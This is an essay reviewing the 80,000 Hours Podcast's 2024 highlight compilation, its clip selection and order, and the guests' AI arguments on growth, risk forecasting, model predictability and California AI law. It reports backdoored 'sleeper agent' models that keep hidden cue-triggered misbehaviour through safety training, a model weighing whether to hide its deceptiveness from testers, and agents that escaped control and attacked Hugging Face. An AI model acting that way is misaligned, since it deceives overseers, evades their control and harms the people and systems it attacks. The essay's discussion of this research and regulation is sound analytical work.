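# The 80,000 Hours Podcast's "2024 Highlightapalooza": its clips, their arguments and the show's focus

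## What the episode is and how its clips were chosen

80,000 Hours' *2024 highlightapalooza* (2024) is a year-end compilation from The 80,000 Hours Podcast, an interview show about large social problems and what a person might do about them. It came out on 27 December 2024, runs for 2 hours 50 minutes and contains 37 clips from interviews with 35 guests. About a third of it concerns artificial intelligence (AI). The rest covers topics including insect sentience, nuclear war, the gender pay gap and frozen bodies.

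80,000 Hours is a British non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers (the name is roughly the number of hours in a working life). It publishes a career guide, runs a job board and gives one-to-one advice. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. 80,000 Hours has reported that it is the main way, after personal contact, that people who get involved in the movement first hear of it. These ties to effective altruism partly explain why the guests include both a fish enthusiast and a specialist in computer security. In one of the clips Rob Wiblin, the show's main host, names the problems that effective altruists tend to put first: AI, the regulation of new technologies, poverty and the treatment of farmed animals. About half the clips touch on one of these.

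The podcast began in June 2017, according to the EA Forum's profile, *80,000 Hours Podcast*. In 2024 Wiblin and Luisa Rodriguez hosted it, and Keiran Harris produced it. Hutchinson (2025), in *Changes to the 80k podcast*, reported about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts. Hutchinson, who had taken over the podcast's strategy, also cited a 2023 survey by the funder Open Philanthropy on what had drawn people to work on global catastrophic risks. Among respondents who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% named the podcast, more than any other 80,000 Hours programme. Respondents could name several programmes, and Hutchinson was arguing for spending more on the show, so the figure doesn't measure what the podcast achieves alone.

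Wiblin opened the compilation by calling it either a "shameless recycling of existing content" or "the single best, most valuable, and most insight-dense episode" of the year, depending on how one looked at it. Both descriptions are more or less fair. Everything between the two-minute introduction and the sign-off had already been released at least once, but a listener gets 37 arguments in about the time that one ordinary interview takes.

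### From interview to clip

A normal episode lasts two and a half hours or more. A couple of weeks after each one, the team releases a highlight reel on a sister feed, 80k After Hours, which 80,000 Hours recommends to anyone "too busy (or daunted!)" for the full episode. The audio engineers, in 2024 usually Simon Monsour, Milo McGuire and Dominic Armstrong, divide each reel into titled chapters. For the compilation, the team took one chapter from each reel.

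Very little cutting remained by then. The feed of Wiblin and Rodriguez's *80k After Hours* lists chapter titles and times for the reels of the eight most recent interviews in the compilation, episodes #203 to #210. These reels run from 19 to 33 minutes, though Wiblin describes them as 20 minutes long. The clip from each interview has the same title as a chapter in its reel, and seven of the eight match the chapter's length to within three seconds. The exception, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith on copying minds into computers, is about 20 seconds shorter. So whoever assembled the compilation could pick from five to seven finished passages per guest.

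80,000 Hours billed the compilation as "one top bit from each episode", though its standard caveat on highlight reels is that the clips "aren't necessarily the most important, or even most entertaining" parts of the interview. A clip also has to make sense without the two hours around it, which probably favours anecdotes, thought experiments and single striking findings over long chains of argument. The shortest clip, from Nick Joseph of the AI company Anthropic, lasts just under three minutes. In the longest, at a little over eight minutes, the philosopher Bob Fischer works through a thought experiment and the objections to it.

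The compilation uses one clip per episode, however good the episode, so by December the year's bookings had already determined who would appear. In the 80,000 Hours newsletter, *2024 in review* (2024) singled out six guests, including the researcher Carl Shulman and the development economist Rachel Glennerster, but the compilation gives those six no special place.

The editors still had some freedom to choose which of a guest's subjects to feature. Four of the six chapters in Godfrey-Smith's reel concern wild nature and the lives of animals, but the team chose the one about uploading minds. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came on mainly to discuss deliberately released pandemics, but his clip is about a parasitic fly. Sella Nevo's interview covered the theft of AI models, but the clip describes how a computer's electricity use or noise can reveal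 its secrets, and doesn't mention AI. These choices don't shift the subject in a consistent direction, and Nevo's clip would be an odd pick if the editors were trying to tilt the compilation towards AI.

### Where the rule bends

The rule holds almost perfectly when checked against the episode numbers. The run from #176 (Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur) to #210 (Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the Wild Animal Initiative) contains 35 episodes. Shulman's interview, #191, came out in two parts with a clip from each, which makes 36 clips. Esvelt's clip brings the total to 37. Labenz also appears twice, but his two interviews are numbered separately, so both are already among the 35.

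Whether an episode was eligible seems to have depended on when its highlight reel came out, not on the date of the interview. Labenz's #176 is included although it dates from December 2023. Its reel, 80,000 Hours' *Highlights* (2024), followed on 15 January 2024. The economist Sam Bowman's episode on housing, #211, came out in December 2024 but is missing. Its reel appeared on 6 January 2025, ten days after the compilation, and Bowman is instead in 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* (2025).

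This matters most for one of Labenz's two clips. In it, he complains that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could not foresee what its next model would be able to do, and he touches on the company's boardroom crisis and a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. All of this dates from late 2023, but a listener could mistake it for a comment on OpenAI a year later, at the end of 2024.

Esvelt's clip is harder to explain. It comes from episode #164, which 80,000 Hours (2023) released on 2 October 2023, almost fifteen months before the compilation and twelve episode numbers before the next oldest source. A very late reel could account for its inclusion, or an editor may simply have liked the passage. Wiblin did not comment on the clip's age, but he mentioned it second when he previewed the compilation at the start.

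### The 37 clips

The table groups the clips by what the guest talks about in the clip, regardless of what the rest of the interview covered, so Nevo is under "other" and Godfrey-Smith is under "consciousness". Vitalik Buterin's clip is a borderline case because it is about technology in general, but his proposal responds to people who want to speed up AI without restraint. Several of the AI clips centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The guests spoke between autumn 2023 and late 2024, and their claims about AI reflect their views at that time.

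| Group | Starts at | Guest | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 22:59 | Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | Safety training can fail to remove a hidden trigger from a model |
| AI | 45:19 | Carl Shulman, researcher | Parents will come to want robot nannies |
| AI | 50:12 | Nathan Labenz, AI entrepreneur | Parents should be wary of virtual friends for children |
| AI | 54:13 | Nathan Calvin, policy lawyer | Waiting for clear proof of danger means legislating too late |
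| AI | 58:08 | Rose Chan Loui, expert on non-profit law | Control of OpenAI is worth a great deal, and its non-profit should not give it away |
| AI | 1:03:11 | Nick Joseph, Anthropic | Making releases wait for safeguards puts commercial pressure behind safety |
| AI | 1:06:09 | Sihao Huang, AI policy researcher | China should set up an AI safety body that others can deal with |
| AI | 1:10:18 | Nathan Labenz | OpenAI should disclose how well it can predict a new model's abilities |
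| AI | 1:15:22 | Ezra Karger, economist | Long-run expectations and worldviews divide forecasters on AI risk |
| AI | 1:18:58 | Carl Shulman | A pause would do more good later than now |
| AI | 1:25:24 | Matt Clancy, economist | Many small frictions may prevent explosive growth |
| AI | 1:29:43 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | Build the technologies that favour defence over attack |
| AI | 2:29:12 | Ken Goldberg, roboticist | Work that forgives few errors will resist robots for decades |
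| Animals | 11:26 | Meghan Barrett, insect scientist | Insect sentience is likely enough to change careers over |
| Animals | 14:47 | Sébastien Moro, science writer | A small reef fish recognises its own face in photographs |
| Animals | 1:42:27 | Kevin Esvelt, biologist | Wiping out the screwworm fly matters more than ending factory farming |
| Animals | 1:46:28 | Lewis Bollard, farm-animal grantmaker | Factory farming has no serious philosophical defence |
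| Animals | 1:49:27 | Bob Fischer, philosopher | Friendship and knowledge do not outweigh extreme pain |
| Animals | 2:42:53 | Cameron Meyer Shorb, charity director | Vaccinating wild animals is a promising way to help them |
| Consciousness | 2:01:03 | Anil Seth, neuroscientist | What we perceive is the brain's best guess |
| Consciousness | 2:04:53 | Eric Schwitzgebel, philosopher | A conscious being might have conscious parts |
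| Consciousness | 2:10:23 | Jonathan Birch, philosopher | Experts were too sure that vegetative patients feel nothing |
| Consciousness | 2:14:34 | Peter Godfrey-Smith, philosopher | Ordinary computers lack brain-wide rhythms that experience may need |
| Other | 2:11 | Randy Nesse, psychiatrist | Natural selection favours a real moral sense |
| Other | 7:17 | Hugo Mercier, cognitive scientist | Humans did not evolve to be gullible |
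| Other | 19:32 | Sella Nevo, security researcher | A phone's microphone can pick up a password from the sound of typing |
| Other | 29:11 | Zach Weinersmith, cartoonist and author | Solar power and mining in space will not pay |
| Other | 35:23 | Rachel Glennerster, economist | Reward firms that find new uses for old drugs |
| Other | 40:29 | Emily Oster, economist | Seniority explains much of the gender pay gap |
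| Other | 1:34:59 | Annie Jacobsen, journalist | A 1983 war game ended in nuclear catastrophe every time |
| Other | 1:38:42 | Nate Silver, forecaster | Effective altruism would do better as several smaller movements |
| Other | 1:57:43 | Elizabeth Cox, film producer | Stories measurably shift public attitudes |
| Other | 2:21:17 | Laura Deming, longevity investor | The lifespan of mice is surprisingly easy to change |
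| Other | 2:24:46 | Venki Ramakrishnan, biologist | Nothing suggests that anyone could revive a frozen brain |
| Other | 2:34:04 | Sarah Eustis-Guthrie, charity founder | Founding a charity brings bigger rewards and bigger costs than expected |
| Other | 2:38:26 | Dean Spears, economist | A programme for small newborns saves lives for a few thousand dollars each |
| Other | 2:46:08 | Spencer Greenberg, social scientist | Fixed principles beat deciding afresh each time |

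Wiblin's spoken introduction previews ten of these clips, three of them about AI, and states at least one more strongly than the written notes do. He previews Silver's clip with the claim that effective altruism "is too big a tent to work well", where the notes have "may be". The notes are closer to Silver's own remark that a single umbrella was "beginning to stretch it a little bit".

### The order

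The clips do not follow the order of the interviews. Wiblin joked that the editors had spent the whole month arranging them in the image of a "Penrose triangle", a drawing of three beams that seem to join in a loop no solid object could form. This followed a joke from the year before, when Monsour credited the ordering to an "eight-dimensional-tetris-like rationale".

Eleven clips in a row, lasting about fifty minutes (45:19 to 1:34:59), deal with AI and technology policy. Only two clips on these subjects, Mowshowitz's and Goldberg's, fall outside this block. Of the nine clips before it, one is about AI, so a listener who stopped there would take the episode for a general science and ideas programme.

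The order of clips within the block seems deliberate. Oster on motherhood and careers leads into Shulman on robot nannies and then Labenz on children with artificial friends, which introduces AI through childcare. Four clips then cover what might restrain AI companies: legislators, a non-profit owner, a company's own rules, and diplomacy with China. Shulman predicts an enormous speed-up in economic and technical change, and in the next clip Clancy gives reasons to doubt that one will happen. The two never debated on the show, and the editing put their views side by side.

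Other clips also follow neatly from the ones before them. Buterin ends on where the deaths in a nuclear war would come from, and the next clip is Jacobsen on nuclear war. Four clips on consciousness end with Godfrey-Smith's doubts about uploading, and then Deming talks about living longer and Ramakrishnan about freezing bodies in the hope of doing so. Ramakrishnan also returns to uploading and asks which of two computer copies would be the real person. The last clip, on personal principles, would lead naturally back to the first, on the origins of morality, though this may not be deliberate.

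There is little public reaction to the compilation on record. The closest is the discussion under Hutchinson's post the following November, where some regular listeners complained about the show's later focus on AI. One commenter wrote that they hadn't played some episodes because it was hard to find two or even four hours of full attention, which is the problem the reels and the compilation are meant to solve.

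## How fast AI will change the world and how dangerous it is

Some of the AI clips seem to contradict each other because the guests have different kinds of AI in mind. The two clips on childcare are the clearest example.

### Robot nannies and artificial friends

Carl Shulman argues against the idea that some jobs will stay human because customers prefer humans. He recalls someone, "maybe" Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, saying that nobody would want a robot to look after their children. Shulman replies that once the technology is mature, parents who refused it would be giving up a lot. A robot would be available day and night and could tutor the child individually, which is among the best-proven ways to help a child learn. It would have data from millions of other children, never slack off when the parents leave the room, and be able to erase anything confidential it overhears.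 Parents could also adjust how closely the child bonds with it.

If incomes are roughly equal, an hour of someone else's care costs about an hour of one's own work, so hardly anyone could afford human care around the clock. The robot would provide it for almost nothing by comparison. To choose a human nanny, parents would have to want one enough to accept both worse service and a far higher price.

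Shulman's argument depends heavily on his stipulation that the robot never harms the child and pursues the goals the parents set. The argument is hard to reject if you accept that stipulation, but a parent who doubts it isn't thereby expressing a preference for human company.

In the next clip, Nathan Labenz discusses products already on sale. He had interviewed the head of Replika, which sells a virtual friend, and came away with mixed feelings. Many of its early users had serious difficulties and grew attached to a very simple program, which Labenz found sad but did not begrudge them. The newer worry was that virtual friends were becoming good enough to compete with ordinary friendships. Labenz was happy for children to use ChatGPT, which answers politely and doesn't compete for their attention, whereas Replika sends notifications to bring users back. An app under pressure from investors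 to grow would probably repeat the mistakes of early social media.

Both guests can be right, because parents choose what Shulman's nanny optimises, while Labenz's virtual friend is optimised for its maker's goals. Still, Labenz gives a reason to doubt that better technology would naturally leave the choice to parents. A firm selling robot nannies would also profit from a child's attachment, and might prefer to control the bonding setting itself.

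Lawmakers and companies have since moved closer to Labenz's position. In October 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 243, which requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, at least every three hours. That month Character.AI, a large companion service, said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Labenz's exemption for ChatGPT also looks weaker now. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT sued the company over his death.

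### What could slow the change

Shulman expects technological and economic change to "intensify enormously" once AI can automate AI research. He also bases his case against an early pause on this view. The economist Matt Clancy doubts that such automation would produce explosive growth (perhaps 20% a year or more).

AI systems learned chess and Go by playing themselves at great speed, but Clancy argues that they can't learn about the physical world this way because nobody has a good enough model of it. Someone has to run real experiments, and a drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to work. People can also cause delays. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may refuse to share the data that would train their replacements, and both sides in a patent dispute can use AI to prolong it.

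In a thought experiment, 100 billion digital scientists hand over blueprints for everything humanity would otherwise invent in the next 50 years. Clancy points out that many countries are already in this position, because they use technology about 50 years behind that of the United States. Their task is easier, if anything, because they can buy advanced chips from existing factories, skip intermediate technologies such as landlines, and borrow abroad to pay for it all. Yet even the top 1% of performers, with good governments and good luck, don't grow by 20% a year as they catch up. The few countries that do grow that fast are nearly always small ones that have found natural resources.

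If income per person in the leading country grows by 2% a year, a 50-year lead makes it about 2.7 times as rich as the follower. A follower growing at 20% a year would catch up in about six years, even with the leader still growing. In the real world, successful catch-up takes decades.

I expect a defender of explosive growth would instead object that the poorer country in the analogy gets the blueprints but no extra workers.

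A hundred billion digital scientists could also do much of the engineering, management and legal work needed to put a blueprint into practice, and with humanoid bodies like those of Shulman's nannies, they could do the building too. The history of catch-up shows only what knowledge achieves without that labour, though it remains good evidence that ideas alone are not enough. 80,000 Hours evidently regards the question as open, since another of its compilations, *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, pairs Tom Davidson's case for explosive growth with Michael Webb's doubts about it.

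The roboticist Ken Goldberg discusses whether robots can supply the labour. Luisa Rodriguez asks him why fully autonomous surgeons won't arrive within 30 or 40 years, and he gives two reasons. First, a warehouse can tolerate dropping 1% of its packages, but a small mistake by a driver or a surgeon can kill someone. Second, robots struggle with anything that bends. Cables, fabric and human organs move in ways that are hard to model or even to see, and a surgeon may have to find a cut vessel in a cavity full of blood.

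Goldberg extends the forecast to cooks, plumbers, carpenters and electricians. Here the second reason must be the main one, because a badly chopped carrot does little harm. Driving suggests that a low tolerance for error delays automation but doesn't prevent it. When the compilation came out, Waymo was already selling rides in driverless cars in several American cities, about fifteen years after Google began the project that became the company.

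Since then, AI has advanced fastest roughly where Clancy's account suggests it would. In mathematics, researchers need no patients or materials, and a computer can check a fully formalised proof. OpenAI has reported that one of its models began producing groundbreaking mathematical results in 2026. AI has also improved faster across a range of tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the two years to about late 2025 as over the two years before. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, around the time companies turned to models trained to reason at length. This supports Shulman on the pace of AI itself, but test scores can't show whether hospitals or building sites have sped up too, so Clancy's and Goldberg's doubts about everything else still stand. AI research, though, is one of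 the fields where those frictions are weakest, because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers.

### Why forecasters disagree about the danger

Ezra Karger helped run two studies of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong measured record of predicting events. Over several months, they made forecasts, debated them and revised them. They had incentives to be accurate and to offer reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

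In the clip, Karger recalls that the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. Those are the tournament's median figures for extinction from any cause. For AI alone, its report gives 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, so the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' rather than six times.

The second study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together eleven "concerned" experts and eleven "sceptics" (nine of them superforecasters), who spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, debating and forecasting. The concerned group began with a median forecast of 25% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.1%. Karger describes this as a 250-fold difference, but the organisers chose participants for their disagreement,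 so it is weak evidence of how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. The concerned experts had also been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in effective altruism. By the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not credit the debate for their change of mind.

Karger's team tested four explanations for the gap:

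| Explanation | What the team found |
|---|---|
| The participants were careless or misunderstood each other | Moderate evidence against: the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case |
| They expected different things by 2030 | Mostly wrong: one of the best short-term questions would close only about 5% of the gap |
| They expected different things in the long run | Substantial support |
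| They had different worldviews | Support, from how each group reasoned about change |

For the second result, the team looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the answer would close about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of opponents. The near-term economic effects of AI accounted for even less of their disagreement. Someone could therefore accept all of Clancy's argument about growth and still have little reason to change their estimate of the risk.

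The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields by 2100, putting the chance at 90% and 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. Goldberg and Clancy say something similar.

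In his introduction in the 80,000 Hours transcript, Rob Wiblin calls the dispute "mostly a disagreement about timing". That goes too far, because the thousand-year question covered large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so some of the agreement came from asking about a wider range of harms. 80,000 Hours' earlier newsletter, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), says more carefully that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

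The disagreement over timing may also stem from the difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which tends to lead to a date like 2450. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large animals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

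The forecasters' record so far favours neither group's estimate for 2100, but it is evidence against expecting slow progress in AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. An AI reached it in July 2025. Mathematics is a favourable case for AI, though, and underestimating progress there doesn't show that a forecaster is wrong about extinction.

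### Knowing what a model will do

Forecasters find it hard to say what AI will do by 2100, and the companies that build it have trouble predicting what even their next model will be able to do. Labenz's second clip, from late 2023, depends on the difference between a model's loss and its abilities. Loss measures a model's error at predicting text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so each can be calculated from the other.

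Companies could already forecast a model's loss well from its size and training data, but Labenz complained that they couldn't forecast whether it would be able to do a particular thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called predicting GPT-5's abilities a "fun little guessing game". Labenz wanted OpenAI to publish its predictions and how accurate they had been, since much of the danger lies in abilities nobody expected.

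Three years later, OpenAI released part of what Labenz had asked for. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed them as a common measure for AI developers. The overfeed.news summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce the mathematical breakthroughs. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 47% across the three models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7.

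Labenz's complaint has held up on the question of which abilities will appear. Pachocki wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, another guest in the compilation, welcomed the figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he also quoted the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

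Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes current models capable, because it describes a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studies models whose weights anyone can download. He estimates that their capability at a given perplexity, a measure based on loss, still rises about half as fast (35% to 75%) as capability at the open-weight frontier. He isn't sure this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

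Comparing companies' models is even harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them more capable. In 2023 Labenz asked which dataset was behind a loss curve, which is still a good question. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of unseen text. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

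In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with the company's own curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pachocki had limits in mind, and a company facing one would have a reason to make its model look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur. They support the proposal and think auditors would catch a trick that crude, but they worry about subtler ones.

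### Behaviour that training doesn't remove

Mowshowitz's own clip discusses the "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and then to misbehave. Ordinary safety training left the hidden behaviour largely in place. Mowshowitz concludes that a developer who doesn't know the cue can never be sure that a model has no such behaviour, whether it arose by accident or through tampering with the training data.

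One objection is obvious: the researchers put the behaviour in the model on purpose. Their experiment shows that the behaviour can survive safety training once it exists, but gives much less evidence about how often it would arise by itself. The objection doesn't apply to the half of Mowshowitz's worry that concerns tampering, because someone tampering with a model would also add the behaviour on purpose.

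In April 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity could detect with high accuracy when one of these sleeper agents was about to misbehave, even if the cue was unknown. The claim that nobody can find hidden behaviour was therefore too strong even then. But the researchers knew that the models they tested had something hidden, and they warned that behaviour planted in this way might be unusually easy to detect.

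Mowshowitz was most unsettled that a model sometimes considered, in its written reasoning, whether to hide from its testers that it was willing to deceive. By November 2026, Pachocki expected a milder form of this in new models as a matter of course. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, he predicts that models will become more aware of when they are being tested or trained, and that the main methods of checking their alignment will become less reliable.

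## What companies and governments should do about AI

The forecasters disagreed about when, or whether, AI's dangers will arrive. Nathan Calvin, a policy lawyer who helped shape California's Senate Bill 1047, says in his clip that anyone extremely confident about this isn't engaging with the subject seriously. He wanted a law that would make sense whether the dangers came soon, later or never.

### Liability and the fate of SB 1047

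SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether the models could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and take reasonable care to prevent it. They would also have needed a way to switch off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state could have sued a developer that didn't comply.

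Calvin likes liability because what a company pays depends on how dangerous its model is. A company that tests its model, finds nothing and harms nobody owes nothing, so a sceptic gives up little by supporting the bill. But delay could be harmful. The computing power used in training was growing faster than exponentially, while the bill had needed a year in the legislature and would need more time to take effect, so lawmakers who wait until the danger is "incredibly clear" will finish too late.

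Luisa Rodriguez agrees about the timing, but finds it "kind of dismissive" to say that the bill costs nothing if the risks aren't real. She mentions money and incentives, and Calvin mainly addresses the money. He says testing is cheap compared with training, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of it. He adds that people insure their houses without being certain of a fire, and he thinks a few per cent chance of a really bad outcome justifies some spending.

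Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the bill also required developers to take steps against other people misusing their models. A company that publishes a model's weights can't control what strangers do with them, so the requirement might lead it to stop publishing even harmless models. Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Calvin's combination of liability and testing beforehand only partly solves this.

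Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, three months before the compilation came out. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Calvin that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected to deciding which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous and escape the rules, while a large one would face strict standards even for basic tasks. Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement published by the California State Senate.

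Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on new models, and to tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's liability for harm, and it caps penalties at $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

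The law's first big test came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Calvin told KQED that the attack was "the first very big example" of AI breaking out in this way. But the state said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

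The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), suggests why. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. It would probably have covered the hack.

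Several opponents of stricter rules then moved towards Calvin's position. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026), though the register of auditors isn't due until 2029. He also issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

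On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment and lacked proper oversight when it tested models it knew to be dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has yet to decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

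Calvin had argued in the full interview that common law has no exemption for harm done by a computer. The suit supports him, but it also somewhat weakens the case for SB 1047, since the state could sue without it. The state lacked information, however. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks to improve later rules, but the law did not require a report on the most important incident of its first year. The Attorney General's Office says that even its subpoenas produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

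### A company's own rules

The California State Senate says SB 53 "codifies" safety commitments that AI companies had already made voluntarily. One of the first was Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023, which committed the company to having particular safeguards ready before it trained or released models with particular dangerous abilities. The policy sorts models into AI safety levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 was the next level up when Nick Joseph, who led Anthropic's training work, gave his interview in 2024.

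Joseph likes the policy because it separates whether a model is dangerous from what to do about it. Someone who doubts that models will ever be dangerous can still agree that if a test shows a certain ability, certain precautions should follow. The policy also gives safety teams the same deadline pressure as product teams, because Anthropic can't sell a model until its safeguards work. Joseph said someone from a safety team asked him every week when ASL-3 would arrive.

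But the company writes the tests, judges the results and can change the rules. Commercial pressure can therefore lead it to work harder to meet the standard or to lower it, and Anthropic has since done both.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, with tighter security and new measures to keep the model from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards were ready for the release, as Joseph had hoped. His separation between testing for danger and choosing precautions was harder to maintain, because the tests gave no clear answer and Anthropic had to choose its precautions anyway.

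Days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Even well-written software isn't enough to protect a model, because of the physical leaks that Sella Nevo describes in his clip.

The larger change came in February 2026, when the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's promise to stop training unilaterally if safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic replaced it with published safety goals, regular risk reports and a separate list of what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but the change removes much of the pressure Joseph described, since a safety team that falls behind no longer automatically delays the next model. SB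 53 makes Anthropic follow its published framework but lets the company rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law doesn't restore that pressure.

### What control of OpenAI is worth

OpenAI's non-profit had controlled its commercial arm since creating it in 2019. By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to free the commercial arm from that control, and Rob Wiblin asked Rose Chan Loui, an expert on non-profit law, what the non-profit should get in return. One figure being discussed was $37.5 billion in shares. Wiblin said that even $40 billion or so would make the non-profit one of the largest charitable foundations, but that he had heard $80 billion might be fairer.

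Wiblin distinguishes what others would pay for control from the least that the non-profit should accept, which might be higher than any realistic offer. The non-profit exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and once it gives up control it can no longer make the company pursue that aim. Chan Loui agrees that this "really can't be paid for". But she adds that the board might see keeping control as a risk, because if investors won't fund a company that a charity controls, the non-profit could be unable to build AGI at all.

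In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan for the non-profit to sell its formal control, and in October it completed a different restructuring. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. After a fundraising round in February 2026, OpenAI valued the stake at more than $180 billion.

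Most of the difference from the 2024 figures comes from the company's growth. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, so $37.5 billion was about 24% of that value and $80 billion was about half. The foundation's percentage is close to the lower of those percentages, but the foundation kept the right that Wiblin and Chan Loui expected it to lose.

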